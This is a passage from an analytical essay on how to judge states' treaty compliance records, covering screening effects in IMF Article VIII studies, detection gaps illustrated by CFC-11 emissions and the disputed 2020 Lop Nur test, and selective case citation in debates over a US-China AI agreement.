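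They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. Signing cut the probability of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signing (95 percent confidence interval −0.7 to 35.6) and by 24.2 points in the following year (3.9 to 43.1).

The 24-point figure is close to the original one, but the intervals are wide, and about a third of the signatories dropped out for lack of a match. Those that remained look unusual. In one matched set, which Simmons and Hopkins call representative, the share with restrictions fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 percent in the four years before signing. Most of these countries were still restricting payments just before they signed, so they had plenty of room to improve afterwards. The estimate may be right for them but too high for signatories in general.

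The figure for the year of signing is also hard to interpret, because the Fund generally didn't let a country accept Article VIII while it still had restrictions. A country that dropped them that year may have done so only to meet this requirement. Matching, meanwhile, can pair countries only on what researchers have measured. Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge that it assumes hidden causes don't affect the result, but the criticism was about those causes.

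### Later verdicts

Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, returned to the case with a method that allows for hidden causes without insisting on the bell-shaped pattern. They first tried several methods on artificial data in which they had planted a hidden cause and knew the true effect. Matching missed the true effect by between 41 and 145 percent, and their own method by no more than 7 percent. (They designed both the method and the test, so the contest wasn't quite neutral.)

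On the real data, Braumoeller and colleagues found that accepting Article VIII made signatories 5.9 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. They estimated that signing would have made non-signatories 10.5 points less likely to do so. They interpret the difference as screening, since the countries that stayed out would have had to change more. The effect stayed between 5 and 10 points for a decade, whereas both earlier studies found that it faded within a few years. They conclude that both sides were partly right.

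If 5.9 points is about right, the commitment itself explains little more than a tenth of the raw 50-point gap between signatories and other states. The comparison is rough because the samples differ somewhat, but it suggests that most of the Article VIII states' good record came from their circumstances and characteristics.

A broader test gives less reason to trust any single estimate. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, took 94 statistical models from sixteen published studies of things that trade rules should hardly affect, such as torture or whether a country has a legislature. They added membership of the world trade regime to each model as a placebo. Chance alone should have produced a "significant" effect about 10 percent of the time, but they found one 34 percent of the time. A treaty on trade in endangered species, which has even less to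 do with torture, appeared to have an effect in 27 percent of the models.

The usual remedies did little. Matching lowered the rate of false results for trade membership to 31 percent, removing fourteen but creating twelve new ones. Chaudoin and colleagues cite the Article VIII dispute as an example of research at risk, but they don't show that its findings are false. A promise about currency restrictions is also a far more plausible cause of currency policy than of torture. They recommend asking how strong the hidden causes would have to be, compared with the measured ones, to eliminate a result.

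The evidence supports the view that Article VIII has a modest effect on behaviour and that a good deal of the compliance comes from states that would have complied anyway, but the size of both effects is quite uncertain. An analyst who cites a state's good conduct under a treaty as proof that the treaty works is probably overstating the treaty's effect.

### Do officials avoid promises they expect to break?

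Screening requires governments to stay out of agreements they don't expect to keep. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017), in *No False Promises*, tested whether the people who make such decisions think this way. They recruited 95 American policy professionals, who had an average of 22 years' relevant experience and included former members of Congress, senior trade negotiators and business executives.

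Each participant read about a trade agreement that would benefit its members more if other countries also joined and complied. Some participants, chosen at random, read that an independent body would promptly punish violators, and the rest read that the treaty had no formal means of punishment. Participants rated how likely they were to sign. They then learned that their own country had a 50 percent chance of failing to meet its obligations, and rated their likelihood of signing again.

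Willingness to sign fell by 0.74 on a five-point scale, or about 15 percentage points. Before the warning, 61 of the 95 put their chance of signing above 60 percent, and afterwards 36 did. The drop was only about 3 percentage points larger with formal enforcement than without it, a difference well within the range of chance.

This counts slightly against the theory that governments mainly fear official punishment. Hafner-Burton and colleagues suspect that participants had in mind reputation or later retaliation by other countries. In a separate task, participants chose between $100 within thirty days and a larger sum within sixty. Those most willing to wait backed away from the agreement more sharply, which fits a concern with distant consequences but doesn't prove it.

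The study supports screening even where nobody can enforce an agreement, but it also shows that the screening is imperfect. More than a third of the participants thought they would probably sign a treaty their country was as likely to break as to keep. The warning also included a reminder that failing to comply could hurt the country's credibility, which may have enlarged the effect. All the participants were American, so the study doesn't show whether Chinese officials feel the same reluctance.

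### Explaining compliance and predicting it

Why a signatory complies may not matter much to someone deciding whether to rely on it. Suppose a treaty has no effect on any state's behaviour. Fifty states already want to do what it requires and would do so 90 percent of the time, while another fifty would do so 30 percent of the time. If forty of the willing states and five of the unwilling ones sign, signatories will comply about 83 percent of the time, and non-signatories will act as the treaty requires only 41 percent of the time. The treaty causes none of this difference, but knowing whether a state signed clearly helps predict its conduct.

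An investor in 1990 who wanted to know which countries might block payments would have done well to check the list of Article VIII signatories, even if von Stein's argument is entirely correct. She suggests that the list was useful for this purpose. The Fund would welcome a country's signature only after the country had given up its payment restrictions, and that requirement kept out most governments that meant to keep using them.

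Screening is less helpful for predicting what a state will do once its circumstances change. A signature obtained through screening shows what a government wanted when it signed. That preference may disappear if a new government takes over or a crisis makes restrictions attractive, and a treaty with no constraining effect will not then keep the state compliant. Those moments test a state's reliability, so the size of the constraining effect still matters to a forecaster, and an estimate of 6 points instead of 27 is discouraging.

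Staying out of a treaty also doesn't mean a state is unreliable. Von Stein thinks the Fund was better at keeping out countries that would break the rule than at bringing in all those that would keep it, because it couldn't make any country sign.

### When a signature predicts badly

A signature is informative only if a state that plans to cheat has less reason to sign than a state that plans to comply. In the imaginary treaty above, suppose all hundred states signed because signing had no drawbacks and brought some benefit. Signatories would then comply 60 percent of the time, the same as states in general, so a signature would not help predict compliance.

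Prestige can lead states to join treaties they do not follow. Belonging to the major human rights treaties helps a state look modern and respectable, and the treaties have little enforcement. Hafner-Burton and colleagues note that Russia has accepted eleven of eighteen global human rights treaties, many of them in the Communist period, and openly violates them.

Access to something valuable can attract insincere promises too. Hafner-Burton and colleagues give the example of Bangladesh, which promised to protect its workers in exchange for Western trade privileges. The United States suspended those privileges in 2013 because Bangladesh had repeatedly failed to meet the conditions on workers' rights. Similarly, if Washington offered advanced chips to any country that signed an AI agreement, a government that intended to break the agreement would want the chips just as much as one that intended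 to keep it.

Pressure to sign similarly makes a signature weaker evidence that a state expects to comply. China signed the Phase One trade deal during a tariff war, when signing offered some hope of relief whether or not China made the purchases it promised. Its signature was therefore poor evidence that it expected to make them.

It also matters whether a state has only signed a treaty or has ratified it. Hafner-Burton and colleagues count the American signature on the Kyoto climate agreement as a false promise, because Washington had no politically workable plan for the cuts. But the United States never ratified Kyoto, and Simmons and Hopkins expect much of the burden of joining to fall at ratification. One could say that the treaty still screened out a state unlikely to comply, but at ratification rather than at signing. The same caution applies to China, which has signed but not ratified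 the nuclear test ban.

American negotiators who want a demanding AI agreement therefore face a trade-off. The more they offer China or threaten it, the more likely it is to sign, but the less they can learn from its signature about whether it means to comply. They could recover some of that information by copying the Fund and asking for the difficult part first. For example, they could require each side to admit inspectors to a data centre before it receives any benefit. A government that planned to cheat might still agree, but it would have more to lose by doing so.

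## How detection shapes the list of known violations

A violation enters a state's record only after somebody finds it and traces it to that state. This is nearly automatic for very public promises. When a government leaves an ally to fight alone, everyone knows, so Simmons can cite an estimate that about 34 percent of alliance treaties over the past two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. Trade promises cover thousands of products, and nobody checks them all. Many analysts assume that governments keep nearly all of these promises, partly because governments carry out about 90 percent of World Trade Organization panel rulings. But a panel rules only when another government has noticed a trade barrier and decided to sue over it. These figures are therefore not good grounds for concluding that states treat their trading partners better than their allies.

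### The gap between true and recorded violations

For any one class of obligation, the recorded violation rate depends on three quantities. The first, *v*, is the share of obligations that the state really breaks. The second, *d*, is the detection probability, meaning the chance that outsiders find a violation and attribute it to the right state. The third, *f*, is the chance that they wrongly record a violation when the state kept its promise. Together they give

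recorded violation rate = *v* × *d* + (1 − *v*) × *f*

The first term covers real violations that somebody found, and the second covers false accusations. An analyst has the recorded rate and wants *v*, which means solving the formula for it:

*v* = (recorded rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

This works only if *d* is larger than *f*. If observers accuse innocent states as often as guilty ones, the record contains no information about conduct.

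The error can be large. Suppose a state has 100 obligations whose violations are easy to see, such as not invading its neighbours, and 100 whose violations are easy to hide, such as not running a secret laboratory. It breaks more of the second kind because it is less likely to get caught, and nobody makes false accusations.

| Class | Obligations | Really broken | Chance of detection | Recorded as broken (on average) |
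|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 5 | 95% | 4.75 |
| Hidden | 100 | 15 | 20% | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 20 | | 7.75 |

The state broke 10 percent of its obligations, but the record shows only 3.9 percent. Conspicuous obligations account for 61 percent of the recorded breaches but only 25 percent of the real ones, so an analyst relying on the record would worry most about these obligations, even though the state complies with them best.

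Dividing the hidden class's recorded rate of 3 percent by *d* gives its true rate, which is 15 percent if *d* is 0.2. But a field counts as hidden because nobody knows how much goes on there unseen, so *d* is unknown. If *d* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, the same record fits a true rate from 7.5 to 30 percent. The uncertainty hardly matters for the conspicuous class, where a *d* between 0.9 and 1 puts the true rate between 4.75 and 5.3 percent.

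A clean record is also weak evidence of good behavior when violations are hard to detect. Suppose a state breaks 15 percent of its obligations, and each breach is independent of the others. If it has twenty conspicuous obligations, its chance of having no recorded violations is about 5 percent, so a clean record would be good evidence that a state breaks less than 15 percent of its obligations. With twenty hidden obligations, the chance is 54 percent.

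Secrecy doesn't always make a state look more reliable than it is, though, because false accusations also distort the record more where detection is poor. If observers wrongly record even 1 percent of kept promises as broken, the 3 percent recorded violation rate in the hidden class implies a true rate of 10.5 percent instead of 15. If they wrongly record 3 percent, the implied true rate is zero. False accusations are probably also more common in hidden fields, because an innocent state can't easily prove that nothing happened.

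### CFC-11 and the stations downwind

Governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol to stop producing CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas used to make foam. The gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can estimate the world's total emissions from a modest number of measuring stations. To identify the country responsible, they need a station close enough to measure the gas before it disperses.

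Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, could trace part of a global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China because two monitoring stations happened to be in the right area, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, both stations recorded spikes when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. Stations outside Asia recorded no such spikes. The team used weather data to simulate where the plumes came from, and reported in Dialogue Earth that the increase came primarily from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces.

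Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was 40 to 60 percent of the estimated global rise. That leaves roughly 5,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year whose source the team couldn't identify. The Conversation (2019) reports shortcomings in the global networks for detecting regional emissions. A country with no monitoring station downwind could have released much of the remainder without a violation appearing on its record. Other parts of China could also have released it undetected.

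Uneven monitoring counts against China in comparisons with countries that have no monitoring station nearby. The delay in detection, however, helped China, because an analyst who looked up its CFC-11 record in 2016 would have found nothing about eastern China, although emissions there had been rising for several years.

The air samples also can't show who was responsible within China. University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* says that the increase probably came from new production but that the study couldn't determine which industry was involved. Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal factories. That suggests weak enforcement more than a government decision to cheat, though it doesn't rule out that local officials knew about the production and ignored it. The episode belongs in China's record as evidence of how well China controls its factories,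 but it is only weak evidence of whether Beijing intends to keep the agreements it signs.

### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

The CFC-11 researchers had a clear signal but struggled to attribute all of it. In the nuclear testing dispute, everyone agrees at least roughly on where the signal came from, but nobody outside the US government claims to know what caused it.

In a speech in Geneva on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of trying to hide them. He also said that China had been preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but he gave no yield for the 2020 test. The speech appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026).

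The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the test ban, responded the same day. Its network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb, and it had detected nothing on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test. Later, more detailed analyses had not changed this finding.

Five days later, China's ambassador in Vienna argued that the monitoring body's statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). The statement is strong evidence against a large explosion, because the network would almost certainly have identified one. But it is very weak evidence against an explosion of a few tonnes, which the network would probably have missed, so it does not show that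 the accusation was groundless.

On 17 February, another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from the area of Lop Nur, China's main test site, and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but an explosion. The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed that its network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

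Independent seismologists were also cautious. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the pattern of waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so it could still have been natural. As Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports, NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. (The American claim, NORSAR's analysis and the monitoring body's statement all seem to rest heavily on the same station, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations that something exploded.)

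These statements are easier to reconcile if the detection probability, *d*, is split into the chance that instruments record an event and the chance that analysts can then identify it. The network recorded an event at Lop Nur that was far too small for it to identify. If the chance of recording a small test were 80 percent and the chance of then identifying it were 10 percent, *d* would be only 8 percent, despite the excellent instruments. A threshold such as 500 tonnes is also a global figure. Liang cites two specialists who think the network may be able to detect tests of a few tons at known test sites, where analysts can compare new signals with those from old explosions.

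Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of one group of tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. They say this neither supports nor disproves the accusation, since the site is large and a test might leave nothing visible from above.

The timing of the accusation is consistent with either a real discovery or a convenient accusation, so the date alone settles little. In 2019 the State Department said that China had "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, without concluding that it had broken the treaty. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention such testing by China. Ten months later the claim was definite. Rodgers and Bermudez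 suggest that American detection experiments between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts interpret old data. But President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement immediately before accusing China. Beijing says that Washington was inventing a pretext.

Even if there was a nuclear explosion, it might not have been a clear violation. Rodgers and Bermudez write that the treaty contains no agreed definition of a nuclear test, while Liang says that the negotiators all understood it to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez also raise the possibility that a safety experiment accidentally produced a nuclear yield. This happened to American scientists several times in the 1950s.

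The dispute changes how much credit China should get for its restraint. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) marked the thirtieth anniversary of China's moratorium by presenting it as a combination of "restraint, reliability, and responsibility". The claim of restraint is well supported for large explosions. The monitoring network has 307 certified facilities and detected all six tests that North Korea declared, so China is very unlikely to have conducted a full-sized test since the network reached that standard. For very small tests, thirty years without a confirmed violation is almost no evidence either way. An analyst should therefore record large and very small tests separately, and mark the American allegation about small tests as unproven.

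That second record matters because small tests are the kind China might most want. SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) argues that China has strong incentives to obtain new test data because it conducted comparatively few tests before 1996. This short testing history made the ban a demanding promise, but it also gives China more reason to cheat where it expects not to be caught. How much credit China deserves for keeping the promise therefore depends on how well monitoring can detect violations.

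The treaty allows inspectors to visit the site only once it is in force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States. By not ratifying, both governments have helped to keep the probability of detection low. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Kommersant's *WSJ*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, says that Washington has also proposed radiation and seismic sensors. Such measures would make China's future conduct much easier to judge, but they may come too late to explain two faint signals from 2020.

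### When better monitoring makes a record look worse

Monitoring improves over time, which makes it risky to compare a state's recent record with its older one. Suppose a state cuts its violations in a hard-to-monitor field from 15 to 10 percent of its obligations, while better instruments raise the detection probability from 20 to 60 percent. The recorded violation rate then doubles from 3 to 6 percent, even though the actual rate has fallen by a third. If there are no false accusations, the recorded rate rises despite better compliance whenever the detection probability rises by a larger factor than the violation rate falls.

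An example from seismology shows how much a new method can add. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) reanalyzed the monitoring network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 in a region that includes Lop Nur. The standard method looks for sudden increases in the energy reaching a station. Kitov's program instead compared the recordings with the known signal shapes of earlier events nearby, so it could detect much weaker signals. It produced 30 candidate events for those three days, while the official bulletin listed one event.

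Analysts haven't reviewed the 30 candidates. Kitov thinks most came from open-pit mines and other industry, since they cluster in certain hours and in places with a history of such activity, and he doesn't attribute any of them to a nuclear test. In earlier studies where analysts did check the results, the method added 50 to 70 percent to the official list, which is a safer guide to how many real events the standard method misses. Someone who plotted small events in the region by year, without knowing that the method had changed, would see a sudden increase even though the actual level of activity was the same.

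The remedy is to apply the new method to the old data, so that every year is judged by the same standard. Seismologists can do this because they keep their recordings. Human rights researchers find it harder because much of their evidence comes from reports written at the time. If an organisation counted only political killings in 1980 and now also counts beatings in police stations, it will report more abuse today even if the police have become less violent. Researchers can't correct for this by recounting the 1980 cases, because the beatings left out of the reports can't be recovered from them.

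Researchers can try to estimate how far the standard has shifted, for example by giving more weight to events that observers would have recorded under any standard, such as massacres. But this assumes that other abuse rises and falls with massacres, so a government that stops killing its opponents and starts locking them up would look more improved than it is. The choice between raw and adjusted counts therefore depends on a judgment about unrecorded abuse that researchers can't derive from the counts.

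Simmons reported in 2010 that the data for assessing compliance had become far more extensive than a few years before, thanks to governments, international organisations and scholars. More data makes violations easier to find, so any comparison unfairly favours the states of the 1970s over those of today. China joined many of its agreements fairly late, so more of its record comes from the period of closer scrutiny.

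Detection can also get worse, which flatters the state. Imagine that a government promises to stop hacking foreign companies for their trade secrets, and that the number of intrusions investigators detect falls from 60 a year to 20. The government may have kept its word and cut its hacking by two thirds. Or it may have handed the work to a smaller and more skilled agency, so that investigators who used to catch 60 percent of the intrusions now catch 20 percent. The count falls by exactly the same amount in both cases. (The companies could also have grown tired of reporting.)

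An investigator can sometimes tell whether a state is hacking less or just being caught less by looking for evidence about detection. If old intrusions keep coming to light years after they began, the recent count is probably too low and will rise. If stolen designs still turn up in competitors' products at the old rate, it is hard to believe that the state has held back. The date of a sharp fall in the count is less useful, because a government that reorganised its hackers in response to the promise would cause a drop at the same time as one that kept its promise.

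### Estimating the violations that nobody found

Detection-controlled estimation is a statistical method used to estimate the true violation rate from records like these. It uses one equation for the chance that someone commits a violation and another for the chance that an inspector detects it. The records contain only detected violations, so a factory with a clean record may have complied or may have broken the rules without being caught. The statistician therefore fits both equations together.

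The method requires a factor that affects detection but not the violations themselves. Suppose a pollution agency assigns its inspectors to factories at random. Experienced inspectors report violations at 30 percent of the factories they visit, and new ones at 15 percent. Because the assignment was random, violations should be about equally common in both groups of factories, so the new inspectors must be catching only half as many.

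That is useful, but it gives only the ratio between the two groups' detection rates. If the experienced inspectors catch every violation, 30 percent of factories break the rules. If they catch half, the figure is 60 percent. To choose between these figures, the statistician has to make a further assumption about either how good the best inspectors are or the mathematical shape of the two equations. Von Stein's model of treaty signing relied on a similar assumption about shape, and the results here can be just as sensitive to it. The simple version also assumes that inspectors never report a violation that didn't happen, which is a risky assumption when the inspectors are governments accusing their rivals.

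The first requirement is also hard to meet for international agreements. Governments don't place monitoring stations at random, and monitoring may change the conduct it is meant to measure. Simmons describes a theory by the political scientist Xinyuan Dai in which monitoring bodies improve compliance by giving voters the information they need to punish a government that violates an agreement. If a new station deters half the violations near it and doubles the detection rate for the rest, the number of recorded violations stays the same. An analyst whose model assumed no deterrence would wrongly conclude that the station had no effect on detection.

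A simpler check is possible when two teams search independently for the same violations. If one team finds 20 intrusions, a second finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists, the second team found a quarter of what the first had found. It therefore probably found about a quarter of all the intrusions, which would put the total near 60, although the two lists together contain only 30. If both teams look in the same obvious places, they will find many of the same cases and the estimated total will be too low.

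None of these methods can do much with a record as short and varied as China's, in which the most important cases are single events. Spending money on detection would probably achieve more. According to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, the United States set off a chemical explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to collect data that will help it recognise very small nuclear tests. Until such work narrows the range for *d*, an analyst estimating a violation rate for a hidden field can state the lowest and highest detection probabilities she would defend, and publish the rate each implies.

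## How advocates choose the cases they cite

An article can't cover a state's whole compliance record, so writers pick a few cases, and readers tend to treat those few as the whole record. The overall impression can then be wrong even if every case is accurate. Two American commentaries published shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026 advise caution about an AI agreement with China, but they use the past very differently.

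### China's record and the difficulty of verification

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire calls China's record of keeping its arms control commitments "poor". He led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and previously worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, so he may have good grounds for this. But he doesn't name a commitment that China broke, so readers can't check the claim.

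The evidence McGuire gives alongside the claim suggests that China is reluctant to sign agreements, which is different from breaking the ones it signs. He points out that China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States, and that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. These strategists also think that Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. If governments tend to stay out of agreements they don't expect to keep, as Hafner-Burton and colleagues' experiment with American policy professionals suggested, a reluctant signatory may even be more reliable than an eager one.

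McGuire's main argument doesn't depend on the claim about China's record. He thinks China won't accept or keep real limits on its AI while it hopes to catch up with the United States and has no fear of reprisal. He expects China would be far more likely to comply if tighter export controls widened the American lead, because Washington could then use its superior models to detect and punish violations. If he is right that compliance depends on incentives, China's past breaches are weak evidence of how it would act once its incentives changed.

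The other commentary, the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, recommends talking to Beijing without signing anything. It argues that compliance would be hard to verify, because a lawful AI research programme looks the same from outside as one that breaks a treaty, and counting a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) is a poor way to measure what it can do. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as warnings, and names Japan, the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq as the states that left or cheated, but not China. Its argument would apply equally to an AI treaty with any other capable rival.

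Both commentaries mention the Biden-era AI talks, to which Beijing sent diplomats instead of technical experts. McGuire sees this as a sign that China wanted to complain about export controls rather than discuss safety. R Street Institute also thinks the choice was a mistake, but adds that the Trump administration seemed to be repeating it by putting the Treasury Secretary in charge. Someone who read only McGuire's account could easily think that only China staffs such talks with people who aren't technical experts.

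One good example is enough to show that a state can sign a treaty and secretly cheat on a huge scale, but to show that a state's record is poor, a writer needs to know how many commitments it made and how many it broke. R Street Institute mostly makes the first kind of claim, but it also says that formal agreements between great powers have "a fraught historical record", and two treaties are too few to show that.

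### The Washington Naval Treaty

In the R Street Institute's account, five naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships, and the agreement seemed to work for about a decade. Japan then withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits, leaving the others with navies designed around rules it no longer accepted.

Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty without breaching it. The treaty's text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), kept it in force until the end of 1936 and allowed any party to end it then by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. The treaty then lapsed for all five powers, which freed Japan's rivals from its limits too. The complaint is still right that those rivals had spent a decade planning their fleets around the limits.

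Downs and colleagues describe the same treaty differently. They report that arms control scholars consider it the most ambitious such agreement ever drafted and the one with the most compliance problems, and that every party broke it. The table shows the ships they cite and two French battleships they leave out.

| Ships | Treaty limit | What the navy built | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga* (United States) | 33,000 tons each | About 36,000 tons each | Disputed |
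| *Atago* (Japan) | 10,000 tons | 20 percent more than announced | Very probably |
| *Gorizia* (Italy) | 10,000 tons | 20 percent more than announced | Yes |
| *Richelieu* and *Jean Bart* (France) | 70,000 tons of new battleships in total | *Richelieu* broke the limit and *Jean Bart* added another 35,000 tons | Yes |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns | About 64,000 tons and 18-inch guns | No, because the treaty had lapsed |

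The two American aircraft carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, are the hardest to judge. The treaty normally limited carriers to 27,000 tons, but it let each navy convert two unfinished warships that it would otherwise have had to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were both conversions of this kind. To justify exceeding 33,000 tons, the Americans relied on another clause, which let navies add up to 3,000 tons to a ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. That clause is about reconstructing existing ships, so its drafters were probably thinking of later refits, and applying it to ships still under construction was a stretch. But no other government challenged the American reading. Downs and colleagues cite the carriers as violations without mentioning the clause.

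*Yamato* shouldn't be on the list, because Japan didn't break the Washington limits by building it. Construction began in November 1937, ten months after the treaty lapsed. The designers had started work while the treaty was still in force, but it restricted building and acquiring ships, not designing them. Japan did deceive other navies about the battleship. Downs and colleagues report that it was 95 percent heavier, and its guns larger, than Japan had announced.

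When Britain objected to France's breach, the French replied that Britain had itself signed a naval agreement with Germany in 1935 that set aside the limits in the Treaty of Versailles. An analyst could reasonably treat the breach as retaliation, which is weaker evidence that a state is unreliable than secret cheating is. Britain found a way to build heavier ships within the rules. The treaty's definition of tonnage, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, leaves out reserve water for the boilers, so British designers filled the anti-torpedo compartments of two battleships with water that the boilers could use.

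Both accounts of the treaty suit the people giving them. Downs and colleagues wanted to show that states cheat on purpose, and their treatment of *Yamato* and the carriers makes violations look more widespread than they were. The Japanese and Italian cruisers are enough to make their point. R Street Institute wanted an example of a state that left and gained an advantage, so it leaves out the cheating that happened while everyone was still a member.

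That omission weakens R Street Institute's argument. The institute says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which implies that tonnage was easy to check. But Robert Kaufman, a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. American naval intelligence was no better at judging Japanese ships after the treaty had lapsed. In July 1945, three months after American aircraft sank *Yamato*, it still wrongly believed that the ship had carried 16-inch guns. If navies could hide thousands of tons of warship, a government could presumably hide an AI training run.

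The Biological Weapons Convention is the more worrying precedent for AI. According to the R Street Institute, the Soviet Union began a massive secret biological weapons program immediately after signing the ban, and the states that complied didn't anticipate it. This extremely serious breach shows what a determined government can do when others can't inspect its laboratories, but not how many other members did the same.

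### The cases against China

Critics who do name Chinese cases often choose them from outside arms control. Common examples are Xi Jinping's 2015 statement about the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, China's rejection of a 2016 arbitration award on its maritime claims there, and its conduct in Hong Kong under the Sino-British Joint Declaration. Each case raises a different legal question, though critics often list them together as broken promises. The Spratly case depends on whether a leader's remark about China's intentions was a promise. The arbitration case depends on whether the tribunal had authority over the dispute, which China denied from the start. The Joint Declaration is a treaty, so China clearly made a commitment, but London and Beijing disagree about what it still requires now that Hong Kong is back under Chinese rule.

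Even if China was in the wrong all three times, only the Spratly statement, which was about militarising the islands, comes close to arms control. The other two cases would support McGuire's claim only if a state that breaks its word over territory is also more likely to break it over weapons. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

### A hopeful list

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Its list of contrary evidence, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (April 2026, last revised in October), aims to show that Chinese officials and prominent figures want to coordinate on AI.

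Very few of the thirteen entries are about what China has done. Six are speeches or documents from officials and state bodies, such as Xi's call in July 2026 for measures to prevent loss of control over AI. Four give the views of individual scholars. Two are political commitments by the Chinese state: Xi's agreement with Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by about thirty countries on making AI safe. The remaining entry is the founding of China's AI safety institute, CnAISDA, in February 2025.

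None of the thirteen entries describes China making a commitment and then honouring it. The clearest example of conduct is the founding of the institute, but China didn't found it to fulfil any agreement on the list. Signing a declaration is also conduct in a sense, but it creates a new commitment.

The list also contains less independent evidence than its length suggests. One scientist, Yi Zeng, appears in four of the thirteen entries, as a leader of the institute, a speaker at the UN Security Council, a signatory of two open letters and a guest on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders. His worries about superintelligence may be sincere, but he can't commit the Chinese government to anything.

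The title of MIRI's collection makes clear that it gathers promising signals, and MIRI presents them as evidence that China is willing to cooperate, not that it is reliable. This selection isn't dishonest, but citing the collection as a compliance record would be a mistake. A hostile compiler could make an equally accurate list drawn from the military strategists McGuire mentions, and it would be just as poor a guide to whether China keeps its promises.

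Both MIRI's collection and McGuire's article cite Xi's agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons. MIRI presents it as one sign among many that China wants to cooperate. McGuire calls it a sensible step but probably a "class of one", because he can't think of another military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. Since they agree about what happened, citing the case again won't settle their disagreement over whether it is typical.

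### What five accurate cases can hide

Suppose a state has made 60 commitments and broken six of them, so its breach rate is 10 percent. A critic cites five of the breaches, and a supporter cites five commitments that the state kept. Both lists are accurate, but a reader who took either one for a fair sample would estimate the breach rate at 100 percent from the critic's list or zero from the supporter's.

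If someone drew five of the 60 commitments at random, all five would be kept ones, as on the supporter's list, 58 percent of the time. All five would be breaches, as on the critic's list, about once in 910,000 draws. A careful reader will therefore notice that a list made up entirely of breaches was almost certainly selected, but can mistake a selected list of kept commitments for a fair sample.

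A reader who knows that there were 60 commitments nevertheless learns much more from the critic's list. It proves that the state broke at least five of them, or 8.3 percent, which is close to the true rate. The supporter's list proves only that the state broke no more than 55, or 92 percent.

It also helps to know how hard the critic looked. If someone with a strong motive to find breaches searches for a year and finds only two, there probably aren't many more, at least among violations that outsiders can detect. A short article that names none, like McGuire's, doesn't support that conclusion, because the author may have left breaches out.

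People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call availability. The secret Soviet weapons programme is easier to remember than a laboratory that a government promised not to build and didn't. This probably favours critics in most debates about treaties, because breaches make news and compliance seldom does. A list of cases can therefore be lopsided without any intention to mislead, since a writer who cites the first cases she remembers will probably cite breaches.

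### When a few cases deserve more weight

One good reason to cite a few chosen cases is to refute a generalisation. Downs and colleagues say that they chose their examples as salient counterexamples, not as typical cases of non-compliance. They were answering scholars who blamed nearly all violations on confusion or lack of capacity, and a handful of deliberate violations is enough to show that this explanation is too simple.

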